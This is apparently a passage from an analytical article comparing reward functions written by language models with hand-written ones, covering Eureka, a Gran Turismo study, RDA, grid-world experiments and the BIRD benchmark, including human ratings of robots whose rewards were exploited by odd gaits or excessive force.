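The researchers then showed 20 students two videos in random order, one of this robot and one of the best robot from the ordinary search. The students had varying experience of reinforcement learning and had not worked on the project. Fifteen preferred the robot trained with human comments, and five preferred the other. The robot that most students preferred ran at 5.58 metres per second and the other at 7.53, so the preferred robot scored 26% lower on F.

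Because of that difference, the search in the main experiment would have discarded the robot that most viewers preferred. The *RF-Agent* figures for sparse training and the expert's reward give a rough estimate of the human-normalised scores, about 1.6 for the faster robot and 0.9 for the preferred one. The preferred robot's reward would therefore have counted as roughly level with the expert's, or slightly worse.

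On their project page, Ma and colleagues say users preferred this video "by a wide margin". If people had no preference between the two videos, 15 or more out of 20 would choose this one about 2% of the time, so the result is probably not luck. But with only 20 answers, the share of similar viewers who would agree could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%.

The larger limitation is that all 20 viewers judged the same pair of videos, so the study compares only two trained robots on one task. Adding viewers would not fix this. The researchers also picked a task where they expected F to leave something out, so the result is weak evidence about Cartpole, where there is much less to leave out. Finally, the viewers gave only a preference, and some of the 15 might have switched if asked which robot better followed the instruction to run as fast as possible.

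The study also did not ask students about a robot trained on the reward written by NVIDIA's expert. Both of its robots learned from rewards that GPT-4 wrote. The study is therefore evidence that F and people can disagree about which of two robots is better, but not that people would prefer a robot trained on the expert's reward.

The code suggests that the expert's work may have influenced the result anyway. Every reward in the exchange takes the same 16 inputs, in the same order, as NVIDIA's function in the Rofunc copy, including the settings for effort, joint limits and falling. The paper doesn't explain this. Perhaps this prompt included the first lines of the expert's function, or perhaps GPT-4 reproduced them from its training data. Either way, GPT-4 used several of these settings from the first round, so the comments weren't its only information about what a good runner should avoid.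 But the settings weren't enough by themselves, since the first round produced the squat jump.

GPT-4 also did not always turn the comments into working code. In the second round it added a penalty meant to discourage having both feet off the ground, but according to the paper's list of observations, the two numbers it used are joint forces, not foot contacts. The code also adds them up over all the simulated robots and deducts the same total from each robot's reward, so no robot could learn from it which of its own steps were jumps. The next robot alternated its legs anyway, because of some other change or by chance. The process stayed on course because a person looked at the result each time and said what was wrong with it.

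People can also be worse judges than F. *ICPL*, by Yu, Tan and colleagues, describes a system in which people compare videos of trained robots and a language model uses their choices to write better rewards. An appendix reposted by HackerNoon describes a volunteer who watched six Humanoid robots without knowing their scores. The volunteer compared the better ones by how fast they seemed to run, and chose one that scored 4.520 over one that scored 5.937. The appendix presents this as a sign that human choices may be suboptimal. If speed was all that mattered, the appendix is right and the volunteer misjudged it. But the volunteer could also have given up some speed for a better gait, as most of the students seem to have done. We can't tell from the two scores which explanation is correct, because F would be the same in both cases.

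## Comparisons with stronger hand-written rewards in racing, manipulation and grid worlds

If language models gain most where the expert's reward is weak, their lead should shrink against a reward that people have spent a long time tuning. Most studies can't test this because they use whatever reward came with the benchmark. An early example is *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which used a language model to write reward code for 17 simulated manipulation tasks. On 13 of them, robots trained on this code did about as well as robots trained on expert-written code, or better, in both success rate and learning speed. This is close to Eureka's 24 of 29, which also includes ties, but Text2Reward did not search through hundreds of candidate rewards.

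### Racing against GT Sophy

GT Sophy is a reinforcement-learning agent that beat top human players at the racing game Gran Turismo. Reinforcement-learning experts and game designers refined its reward over time, which makes that reward much harder to outperform than a typical benchmark reward. Its eight terms encourage progress along the track and overtaking, and penalise leaving the course, hitting a wall, touching another car and steering jerkily. One term estimates who caused a collision and, only if the agent was at fault, penalises it by the square of the difference in velocity.

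In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tried to match this reward starting from one sentence. (Eureka's first author is a different Ma.) They told GPT-4o that the agent should "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship", and gave it a list of the variables describing the cars and the track. They wrote no fitness metric for the search because good sportsmanship is about as hard to put into a formula as the reward itself.

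In each round, GPT-4o writes ten reward functions and a filter keeps five. The researchers train an agent on each of the five for a fifth of the time used to train a full GT Sophy agent. GPT-4.1, which can process images, then compares every pair of agents. It receives up to three minutes of each agent's driving, cut into 15-second clips, along with data such as the cars' positions, and describes what the two cars do. A language model reads all the descriptions and picks the better agent.

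Five agents make ten pairs. To turn the ten verdicts into a ranking, the researchers fit a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each agent a strength b such that

P(agent i beats agent j) = bᵢ / (bᵢ + bⱼ)

A researcher watches the agent with the highest b and writes comments on its driving. The next prompt includes these comments and that agent's reward function. After four rounds, the researchers do three full training runs with the last winning reward.

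The filter was meant to save training time by checking whether a new reward would have agreed with GPT-4.1's earlier verdicts. Its score is the share of pairs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. The researchers estimate that this score predicts an agent's quality comfortably better than chance only after about 100 verdicts, and each round added ten. They conclude that the filter probably did little in these experiments.

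The judge, GPT-4.1, did better. Ten people who knew the game labelled pairs of agents without knowing which reward had produced them. They agreed with each other 78.5% of the time, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them 74.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It reached 71.5% with only the driving data and 63.0% with only the video, so most of its accuracy came from the driving data.

### What counts as beating GT Sophy

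To test an agent, the researchers start it in last place in a four-lap race against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. They run a hundred races, keep the middle half of the results and average the finishing positions. An agent is "valid" if it stays within limits on the time it spends touching other cars and the time it spends off the course. An agent that exceeds either limit gets last place, however fast it was. The researchers trained five GT Sophy agents and set each limit at the highest value among them, which favours GT Sophy because it passes by definition.

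They ran the full search ten times. They also ran it ten times with a single reward per round, and ten times with a language model's description of the driving in place of the person's comments.

| | Full system | One reward per round | No human comments | GT Sophy | Human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid agents | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Better average finish than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | – | – |
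| Distance to first car, best agent (metres) | 243 | 269 | 320 | 318 | 549 |

The paper's last column, "Human Expert", shows the results of a person driving the car. That person has over 25 years' experience with the Gran Turismo series and regularly ranks in the top 5% of players worldwide. The human-written reward is in the GT Sophy column. The second column, "Text2Reward", shows new runs in Gran Turismo, not results from Xie and colleagues. The paper uses that name because Text2Reward also writes one reward at a time.

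The last row gives the average gap between the agent and the leading car. A smaller gap is presumably better, since the agent starts last and has to catch the leader, but the paper doesn't state this. The human driver's result fits this reading, as the driver has the largest gap in the table and GT Sophy is better than nearly all human players.

That row also shows only the best of each set of ten searches. The 75-metre lead over GT Sophy is therefore one agent's result, and seven of the ten full searches produced agents that did not finish ahead of GT Sophy on average. Three in ten is still impressive against a reward that specialists had refined for so long. A developer who can run several searches could reasonably expect to find an agent that beats GT Sophy, though each search takes about as much training as four GT Sophy agents, not counting the final training runs.

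The human comments seem to have mattered more for clean driving than the number of candidates. Eight of ten agents were valid with comments and one reward per round, but only three were with ten rewards per round and no comments. The gap between ten valid agents and three is very unlikely to be luck, though the gap between three agents that beat GT Sophy and one could easily be. Without a person, the agents' performance diverged over the rounds, and the researchers think they mostly failed by colliding too much or leaving the track. The person who commented was one of the researchers, so the experiment compares a reward that experts wrote with one that a model wrote while an expert watched the results and told it what was wrong.

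GPT-4o rarely missed an important ingredient, but it had more trouble choosing the weights. All 200 reward functions from the full system rewarded progress and covered collisions and track limits, and 91% also penalised jerky driving. By changing only the weights, the researchers could make nearly all of these functions correlate almost perfectly with one whose agent had beaten GT Sophy. They then reweighted the final rewards of two poor searches in this way and retrained the agents. One agent improved, while the other finished higher but collided more. Eureka makes much the same criticism of human designers, that they are better at choosing ingredients than at combining them.

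Finishing ahead of GT Sophy within the two limits also does not establish better sportsmanship. The contact limit counts all contact time, even when another car runs into the agent, whereas GT Sophy's designers thought fault important enough to give it a separate, complicated term. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues note that human experts usually judge agents intended for the released game, but did not use such judges for the final comparison. All the races also used the same car and track.

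The researchers also asked for two behaviours that nobody had trained in this game before, racing in reverse and drifting as much as possible. People who watched judged that one search was enough for each. Neither behaviour had a hand-written reward to compare against, so these results instead show that a language model can write a usable reward for a task no expert has worked on.

### Robots judged on video

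*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) replaces human feedback on what went wrong with feedback from a model that watches the robot. The system, RDA, uses GPT-5 to split an instruction into subtasks and write a reward with terms for each. GPT-5 then views three runs of each trained robot, scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, and explains the score. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score, and GPT-5 uses the explanations to revise it.

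The researchers tested RDA on 12 tabletop tasks from the ManiSkill benchmark and four humanoid robot tasks from HumanoidBench. Each search had five rounds, with four candidates per round for ManiSkill and eight for HumanoidBench. They measured success with each benchmark's own check. To measure "alignment", they had GPT-4.1 rate five videos of each robot four times, on a scale from 1 to 5, for how well it followed the instruction. They used three random seeds per task and report averages.

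The human rewards came from the benchmarks' developers. On ManiSkill, the success rate was 17% with the sparse reward, 74% with the developers' dense rewards, 87% with Eureka and 90% with RDA. The alignment scores, in the same order, were 0.28, 0.68, 0.87 and 0.95.

Beating a capable human reward is better evidence for language-model rewards than beating one that hardly works. The developers' rewards were still at a disadvantage, because the researchers chose the learning algorithm and network themselves and used the rewards without adjusting them. RDA could try 20 rewards per task with that learner and keep the one that worked best with it.

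RDA's success rate depended heavily on the number of candidates per round. In a separate test on one task from each benchmark, it was 20% with one candidate, 51% with two and 100% with eight. Eureka reached 50% in the same test. Starting each new round of training from the best robot so far raised Eureka's rate to 55%, and adding the analysis of the videos raised it to 83%. Training with the human rewards used neither of these additions.

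On HumanoidBench, the human reward succeeded only 8% of the time, while RDA succeeded 42% of the time and Eureka slightly more often. The human reward is a weak baseline here, even if experts wrote it, so these tasks provide little evidence about how rewards written by language models compare with good human ones.

The alignment scores on HumanoidBench are 0.25 for the human reward, 0.47 for Eureka and 0.70 for RDA, but the human figure is hard to interpret. HumanoidBench has no written task descriptions, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own. For one task, they wrote that the robot should walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. RDA and Eureka received this instruction before writing their rewards, but the benchmark's developers wrote theirs without it, so a robot trained on the developers' reward loses marks if it moves the package in some other way.

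The comparison between RDA and Eureka is fairer, since both had the same instruction, model and number of candidates. It also shows how success and alignment can come apart. Early in the search on the package task, RDA's robot was already succeeding every time, but it leaned its torso on the box instead of using its hands, and its alignment score was 0.30. GPT-5 noticed the weak hand contact and changed the term for moving the box:

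forward reward = forward motion × min(left-hand contact, right-hand contact)

Because the formula takes the smaller of the two contact scores, the robot earns little for pushing unless both hands are on the box. The alignment score rose to 0.68 over the search, compared with 0.28 for Eureka, whose robot threw the package. Selecting only on success would not have favored this change, because the success rate was already at its maximum.

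These scores are GPT-4.1's ratings of the videos. Lee and colleagues don't report comparing them with human judgments, although the Gran Turismo study made that comparison for its own model. RDA also used GPT-5 to choose its winning rewards, based on much the same criteria that GPT-4.1 then used. This gives RDA an advantage similar to the one Eureka has when the comparison uses F. The researchers used a different model for the final ratings to reduce this bias.

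The paper's scale is also inconsistent. Scores are described as the average rating divided by 5, which would make 0.2 the lowest possible score, yet the human reward gets 0.08 on the package task. At least one of the charts must use a different scale. The order of the methods is probably right, but the exact gaps between them are less reliable.

### Tuned rewards in grid worlds

The hand-written rewards in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) are the easiest to compare with a model's, because on each task the final agents all trained for the same small number of episodes and the results are averages over whole sets of runs. Nine of the paper's 13 tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In DoorKey, for example, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The other four are MuJoCo tasks, two in which an arm reaches for a target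 and two in which a simulated body runs or hops.

The paper describes the human rewards as "human-designed reward functions with tuned bonus magnitudes". It doesn't name their author, who was presumably one of the researchers, or say how long the tuning took. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, wrote the other rewards. In one condition, the researchers used its first attempt. In another, they trained an agent briefly on each attempt and let Haiku revise the reward up to three times, based on the success rate, the average reward and automatic warnings about likely faults. In the grid worlds, these trial runs increased the total training by up to 50%.

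The table gives average success rates in percent over the last 100 training episodes, except in the last two rows, which give the average return (total score per episode). Each figure averages ten runs, except those for the revised rewards in the last two rows, which average six.

| Task | No added reward | Model, first attempt | Model, revised | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
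| DoorKey 5×5 | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |
| MultiRoom | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Reacher | 65.0 | 77.0 | 73.7 | 75.4 |
| FetchReach | 6.5 | 7.5 | 12.8 | 8.0 |
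| HalfCheetah (return) | 1,864 | 2,190 | 2,215 | 2,287 |
| Hopper (return) | 453 | 485 | 472 | 462 |

By the averages alone, the model's revised reward beats the hand-written one on seven tasks and loses on six, while its first attempt wins six and loses seven. Wang and colleagues do not test these differences for significance, but a rough calculation from the spreads they report puts the gap on KeyCorridor at about five standard errors and every other gap at two and a half or less. This suggests one clear win for the model and 12 results that are ties or close to it. Wang and colleagues write that they do not interpret the results as showing that model-written rewards generally dominate hand-crafted ones.

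On LavaGap and FourRooms, the average was highest with no added reward, so neither the human-written nor the model-written reward helped. Comparing only those two rewards would not have shown this.

The win on KeyCorridor, at 86.7%, is also less solid than it looks. The paper includes five smaller reruns of the standard set-up on this task, used as baselines for other tests, with at most five seeds each. Their averages ranged from 35% to 71%. All five are above the hand-written reward's 29.2%, so the model probably has an advantage on this task, but perhaps half as large as in the main table.

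### How the model's rewards failed

Wang and colleagues read Haiku's first attempts and found two common faults, one of which they call reward flooding. In DoorKey 8×8, one reward function gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles to collect it, reaching the goal only about 5% of the time. Another gave 0.25 for opening the door but 0.01 for every step spent holding the key, so holding the key for 25 steps gave as much reward as opening the door. After Haiku removed the per-step bonus and made other changes, the agent succeeded 99% of the time.

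The other common fault was misunderstanding the environment. For instance, Haiku mixed up the numbers that stand for actions or used variables that didn't exist. These mistakes disappeared when Haiku received a complete description of the interface, so the original prompt seems to have partly caused them. A few rewards also had bonuses too small to guide the agent.

The automatic warnings also had faults. One of them fired when the average reward was high but the success rate was low, which is a sensible sign of flooding in a grid world. HalfCheetah and Hopper have no success event, so their success rate is always zero and the warning fired every time. In response, Haiku removed useful parts of its rewards. The researchers replaced the warning with one based on whether the return was rising or falling, which stopped the false alarms but did not clearly improve the results. On Hopper, training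 for 1,600 episodes instead of 1,000, with no new reward, raised the return from 453 to 882, far above the return from any designed reward in the table.

First attempts also varied widely. On DoorKey 8×8, the success rate had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points across ten of Haiku's rewards trained with the same random seed, compared with 0.3 points when one reward was trained with ten different seeds. The average of 58.3% therefore comes mostly from a mix of rewards that work nearly every time and rewards that hardly work at all. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* reports the same pattern with its own system: the average candidate fails, and finding a good one takes several runs.

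Whether a study reports the best run or the average can therefore change which reward looks better. If half of a model's rewards succeed every time and half never do, the best of ten will almost certainly succeed every time, while the average success rate is 50%. A hand-written reward that succeeds 90% of the time is worse than that best reward but better than the average. The best run is the relevant figure for a developer who can train on many rewards and reliably pick the best one, while the average is more relevant to someone who can train on only one.

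Much of the benefit of revision also comes from selecting the best of several rewards. When the researchers had Haiku write three independent rewards and kept the one that did best in a short trial, that reward reached 92.3% on DoorKey 8×8 and 60.1% on KeyCorridor. Revised rewards scored higher, but with ten runs each, the differences could be due to chance.

### Better models and better prompts

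Haiku's poor first attempts may reflect its small size and the short prompt more than the abilities of language models in general. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with a fuller prompt that described the whole interface and warned about the common faults. They also added two stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The figures are again success rates in percent, averaged over ten runs.

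| Model | DoorKey 8×8, first attempt | DoorKey 8×8, revised | KeyCorridor, first attempt | KeyCorridor, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 79.2 | 94.6 | 52.1 | 46.5 |
| Opus 5 | 91.1 | 99.9 | 84.2 | 99.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5 | 99.6 | 62.7 | 77.9 |

With the fuller prompt, revision raised the average in five of the six comparisons and lowered it in one, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The fuller prompt apparently removed much of the need for revision.

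The hand-written reward for DoorKey 8×8 already succeeds every time, so a model can at best match it. On KeyCorridor, Opus 5's first attempts, written before it had seen any training runs, succeeded nearly three times as often as the hand-written reward, even though that reward's bonuses had been tuned. However, the paper mentions tuning only the size of the bonuses. A person who could also change what the bonuses were for, as the models could, might have closed much of the gap.

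## Human ratings of high-scoring robot behaviour in the BIRD benchmark

The studies above used different language models, learning algorithms and amounts of training, so their results are hard to compare. Few included people's opinions of the trained robots. In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* addressed both problems. It introduced BIRD, a benchmark that runs published reward-writing methods in a single program under the same conditions. Two of the researchers also watched videos of the robots and rated their behaviour.

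### Six methods under the same conditions

All of these methods follow the same basic loop as Eureka, and BIRD's code represents each one as a list of settings for that loop. Methods that share a setting run the same code for it, so accidental differences between implementations, such as how they break ties, can't affect the comparison.

The researchers compared six methods, including the familiar Eureka, RF-Agent and RDA. REvolve keeps several separate populations of rewards and produces new ones by altering or combining the better ones. R* moves terms from one reward to another and tunes their numbers automatically. CARD produces one reward per round and skips training if the reward ranks failed runs above successful ones. Claude Opus 5 wrote the rewards for all six methods. Each search trained 40 robots, in five rounds of eight candidates, except CARD's, which trained four.

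The 21 tasks come from four suites. One, *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025), simulates a robot arm that helps a person with limited movement. Another, *HumanoidBench* (Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues, 2024), simulates a full-size humanoid robot.

| Suite | Tasks | Benchmark score (F) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 10 jobs for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer | Share of runs that pass the suite's own success check |
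| MuJoCo | 5 control tasks, such as hopping | A physical quantity, such as distance covered |
| Assistax | 4 care tasks, such as feeding | Share of steps with the tool on target and a condition on contact force met |
| HumanoidBench | Walking and crawling | Average forward speed as a share of 1 metre per second; for crawling, multiplied by the share of time inside a tunnel |

REvolve did best on every suite except HumanoidBench, where RDA did better. The differences among the other methods were mostly too small to be reliable. CARD did worse, but by less than one would expect given that it had about a tenth of the training. Later rounds brought less and less improvement. The researchers think this is because most rewards are weighted sums, and revision mainly adjusts the weights.

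They also tested 30 individual design choices by switching each one on in Eureka, RDA and CARD, wherever it applied, over nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the saved version of the robot that earned the most under its own reward, instead of the final version
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- ranking candidates by task success
- letting the model see the last four turns of its conversation.

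The first of these changes only which robot the search keeps, not the reward. With 30 choices tested, about one would probably look helpful by chance even if none of them worked, so the list may include a choice that doesn't help.

Some well-known ideas are missing from it. In Eureka, scores fell by more than a quarter when GPT-4 no longer received feedback on the separate terms of its reward, but such feedback had no clear benefit in BIRD. Starting each robot's training from the best robot so far helped in the RDA study but also had no clear benefit in BIRD. The earlier results may still be right for their own tasks and models. For example, GPT-4 in 2023 may have needed help that Opus 5 does not.

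In another test, the researchers let Eureka write 16 candidate rewards per task and varied how many it wrote at once. On seven of the ten Meta-World tasks, writing all 16 in one batch worked as well as spreading them over several rounds of revision. Revision helped on the other three, which were among the harder tasks.

### Two simple recipes

The researchers next tried to build a better method from simple parts. They started from RDA, changed one or a few related settings at a time, and tested each version on the four Meta-World tasks that existing methods had not mastered. After 24 versions, they stopped at one that scored 0.21 higher than RDA on a scale from 0 to 1.

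This method, ERA-U, makes five changes to RDA. The language model explains its design before writing the code. For each robot, the search keeps the saved version that earned the most under its own reward. The model that judges the videos gives two scores on a continuous scale, and it also receives measurements of the robot's state. A new reward replaces the current one only if it does better. ERA-U never uses the benchmark score or the reference reward during its search. A second method, ERA-S, is identical except that it ranks candidates by the reference reward or, on Meta-World, by the success check.

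ERA-S ranked first overall among the methods and ERA-U second. The 0.21 figure probably overstates ERA-U's advantage, because the researchers measured it on the tasks they had used to choose the settings. But both methods kept their ranks when the researchers removed all seven tasks they had used at any point in development. The lead varies a good deal from task to task. Every method got full marks on one task. Of the other 20, ERA-S had the highest average on nine, ERA-U on three, and the two tied for highest on one. Older methods had the highest average on the remaining seven.

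### When the expert's reward is the yardstick

On Meta-World, the methods that use a score during the search select model-written rewards by the success check. On the other three suites, they select by how much of the reference reward the trained robot collects, so the selection depends on a formula written by a human expert.

This changes what it would mean to beat the expert. Call the reference reward H and the model's reward R, with A(R) again standing for the robot trained on R. If H is also the score, R beats the expert when

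H(A(R)) > H(A(H))

A robot trained on the model's reward can collect more of the expert's reward than a robot trained directly on the expert's reward, because the model's reward may be easier to learn from. This couldn't happen with a perfect learner, which would collect as much of the expert's reward as possible when trained on it. The result can't show that the model's reward has better priorities than the expert's, because the expert's reward is the measure used to compare them.

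BIRD doesn't compare rewards written by language models with rewards written by human experts. None of the competing methods trains on the reference reward, so the statement in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* that model-written rewards typically far surpass human ones is based on earlier work. The researchers did train robots on the reference rewards for MuJoCo, but only to collect examples of competent behaviour for a separate measurement.

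That measurement asked how much the model's rewards resemble the reference rewards. It used a distance called EPIC, which disregards progress bonuses of the kind that leave the best policy unchanged. A distance of 0 means that two rewards favour the same policies, and unrelated rewards are about 0.7 apart. On Meta-World, the average distances were about 0.2 to 0.3, and on MuJoCo about 0.3 to 0.45. The formula behind the distance is

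distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards after the adjustment for bonuses. The distances therefore correspond to correlations of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 on Meta-World and 0.6 to 0.8 on MuJoCo. These are much higher than most of the correlations for Eureka's original rewards, though the tasks, the language model and the measure all differ.

More rounds of search did not bring the rewards closer to the experts'. On Meta-World, the distance fell significantly in one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten. A reward's distance from the expert's also barely predicted how well its robot scored. On these two suites, the models' rewards seem to have largely matched the experts' priorities from the first round, and the later gains probably came from rewards that were easier to learn from. There are no such measurements for Assistax or HumanoidBench, where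 the robots behaved worst.

### What the raters saw

The two raters watched 257 clips from 22 tasks, including one Assistax task that was not in the main comparison. They rated each clip for completion (whether the robot had done the task) on a five-point scale. On every suite except MuJoCo, they also rated naturalness (whether the robot had done the task in the way they expected). They didn't know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the study's purpose because they had co-written the paper.

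Across all the clips, the benchmark score had a rank correlation of 0.58 with completion ratings and 0.47 with naturalness ratings. The margins of error overlap heavily, so the difference between the two correlations is uncertain. The differences between suites are larger. The averages below are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Suite | Clips | Average score | Average completion rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
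| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

Human ratings correlate less with scores on MuJoCo than on Meta-World. MuJoCo scores often depend on speed or distance, which people find hard to judge by eye, whereas in a Meta-World task anyone can see whether a drawer is open.

The low correlations on Assistax and HumanoidBench have opposite causes. On Assistax, people rated the behaviour higher than the benchmark scores did. They saw an arm reach the patient and hold a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away for them to tell whether the tool was touching the right spot, so the score was probably the better guide to whether the robot had done its job. On HumanoidBench, people rated the behaviour much lower than the benchmark scores did, because the robots stayed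 upright and moved forward in a way the raters would not describe as walking. These ratings were closer than the scores to what most owners would want.

The Assistax correlation is also imprecise. Its margin of error runs from 0.00 to 0.76, so it could be nearly as high as Meta-World's.

The raters' scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness, and the researchers conclude that naturalness is hard to agree on. Most clips had only one rater, so these correlations come from 24 clips for completion and 17 for naturalness. With so few clips, the true correlation for naturalness could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The raters also gave identical ratings slightly more often for naturalness (53% of the time) than for completion (42%). If most naturalness ratings are close together at the bottom of the scale, small disagreements can change their order,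 which lowers the correlation even when the raters nearly agree.

Raters' confidence in judging whether behaviour looks natural seems to depend on the robot's body. On HumanoidBench, they gave the lowest possible score in 70 of 73 naturalness ratings and marked all 73 as high-confidence. They were highly confident in only 60% of their naturalness ratings on Meta-World and 47% on Assistax. People know what walking looks like, but they have weaker expectations about how a mechanical arm should open a drawer.

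Naturalness ratings also followed the raters' own completion ratings closely, with a correlation of 0.83. Robots rarely look natural when they fail at a task, so much of the naturalness rating may repeat the completion rating. When raters thought a robot had completed its task, they usually didn't object to how it did so. Of the 75 clips they rated high on completion, they rated 11 low on naturalness.

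### Walking and crawling

In the HumanoidBench failures, by contrast, the reference reward was high but both human ratings were low. Sferrazza and colleagues define the walking task as moving forward steadily at about 1 metre per second without falling. In the crawling task, the robot should keep the same speed inside a tunnel. The reference reward for walking multiplies scores for upright posture, speed and low effort. The crawling reward replaces the score for upright posture with scores for keeping the body low and staying inside the tunnel.

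Of the 67 robots the raters saw on these tasks, nine collected more than 75% of the reference reward. The raters judged all nine unnatural, and the researchers describe robots that flail frantically. The 75% is probably a share of the 700 points that count as success on this benchmark. If so, these robots had passed 525 points but had not necessarily reached 700.

Reinforcement learning often finds strange solutions, so the flailing might have been a quirk of training. To rule this out, the researchers wrote two controllers by hand. One hops along facing backwards and the other rocks in place. Both scored about as high on the reference reward as the trained robots.

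Hopping backwards succeeds because Sferrazza and colleagues measure forward speed along a fixed direction on the ground, not the direction the robot is facing. A robot that turns around and hops backwards in that fixed direction therefore has the right speed, and it can be upright while it does so. The reward, as BIRD's researchers describe it, has no term for facing forwards or for stepping with alternate legs.

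Rocking probably works because the robot earns its reward at every time step, and a rocking robot moves forward about half of the time. If each of the 1,000 time steps in a run is worth at most one point, and the robot loses nothing while it swings back, it can earn around 500 points without going anywhere. Average forward speed, BIRD's own score for the main comparison, should reveal rocking because the forward and backward movements cancel out, but it would not reveal the backward hop.

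The fault in this case lies in the human-written reward. The language model wrote the rewards that the robots trained on, but most methods used the human-written one to choose which of them to keep, and it didn't distinguish walking from hopping. The model was also not told to make the robot look natural. An engineer given the same instruction would probably have assumed a normal walk, and would have noticed the hopping in the first video. In the Humanoid test with Eureka, a person provided that kind of correction by commenting on each video.

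### Scratching a patient's arm

In the Assistax scratching task, the robot should touch an itchy spot on a person's arm with a force of 3 newtons, about the weight of a 300-gram object, while moving its tip at 0.1 metres per second. One robot earned at least 75% of the reference reward even though it at one point applied more than 3,000 newtons, more than a thousand times the intended force. The researchers note that this force is enough to cause severe pain, citing international guidance on robots that work alongside people.

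The formula that Hinckeldey and colleagues give for the scratching reward helps to explain how a robot can do this and still score well:

scratch = (v/v*) e^(−v/v*) × (f/f*) e^(−f/f*)

Here v is the speed of the tip and f the contact force, and v* and f* are their targets of 0.1 metres per second and 3 newtons. The robot receives this term only within 10 centimetres of the spot. Each half of the formula peaks at about 0.37 when the robot hits its target. The second half falls to 0.03 at five times the target force and is effectively zero at a thousand times. It never becomes negative, so a robot that applies crushing force for an instant loses only the scratching reward for that instant.

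The robot also earns up to 1 point per step just for having its tip in the right place. The scratching term has a weight of 4, so perfect scratching adds 4 × 0.37 × 0.37, or about 0.54. Ignoring the small penalty for motor effort, a robot that keeps its tip on the spot but never scratches properly can earn 1 of the available 1.54 points, or 65%. To pass 75%, it needs to scratch well only some of the time and can press with any force the rest of the time.

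The peak of 3,000 newtons probably came from a brief collision. Assistax simulates rigid bodies, with no soft tissue to cushion an impact, so a real patient might feel less force. Even so, a robot that behaves this way in simulation would be unwelcome near a real arm.

Besides the task reward, Assistax has an optional preference reward that would have revealed the problem. By default, it gives full marks for forces between 1.5 and 3.5 newtons and for a gentle range of speeds. The robot scored poorly on it, but the search did not use it. Selecting on both rewards would have been a simple fix. A gentle touch, unlike a natural walk, is easy to define with a formula, and the suite's designers had already done so.

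The preference reward would have been incomplete, because its force part also falls to zero without going below it. That part is already negligible at 10 newtons, so a firm press and a crushing blow get almost the same score. The formula reflects what a patient likes but not what injures them. A safe reward would need a heavy penalty for dangerous force, or a rule that ends the run, as NVIDIA's Humanoid reward does when the robot falls.

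### Judging robots by video

Several methods avoid a faulty formula by having a model judge the robot's behaviour visually. RDA and ERA-U depend on this, and in the Gran Turismo study the model's judgments were close to people's. The BIRD ratings suggest that this works less well when the important facts are hard to see, such as how hard a sponge presses on someone's skin. RDA's results were less consistent on Assistax and HumanoidBench, and the researchers suspect this was because the model judged from images.

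On low-scoring robots, Opus 5's ratings were about as close to the benchmark score as the human raters' were. On high-scoring robots, its ratings were off by about 0.42 on average, compared with 0.23 for people. High scores leave little room for overrating, so Opus 5 must mostly have rated these robots below their scores. A search that relies on such a judge will have trouble telling a good reward from a very good one. However, the benchmark score is unreliable on HumanoidBench, so Opus 5's rating may be more accurate than the score in some of these disagreements.

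In some clips, the camera angle hid the relevant part of the scene, and the model judging the clips rated them anyway. The researchers discovered this only because people looked at the clips. They recommend giving the judge measurements, such as speed, whenever the task depends on something the video doesn't show. ERA-U gives its judge such measurements, and it came second overall, behind ERA-S, without using the reference reward or the benchmark score. Evidently, a judge with known weaknesses can still guide a search, at least on tasks where success is easy to see.

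*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems with a four-legged robot. The researchers asked it to trot, moving diagonally opposite legs together, and had three video models rate the result from 1 to 5. A separate program calculated an accuracy score from the simulator's data. The robot trained with the researchers' own method received a rating of 4.67 and had an accuracy of 87%. A robot trained with Language to Rewards received 4.61, but its accuracy was 10%. A third robot, trained with LAPP, received 3.94 with an accuracy of zero.

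The accuracy score is the product of survival, speed, leg coordination and smoothness, so any of the four could cause a low score. But the video models were given facts about falls from the simulator and still rated these robots highly. The researchers conclude that such ratings alone can't establish correct coordination.

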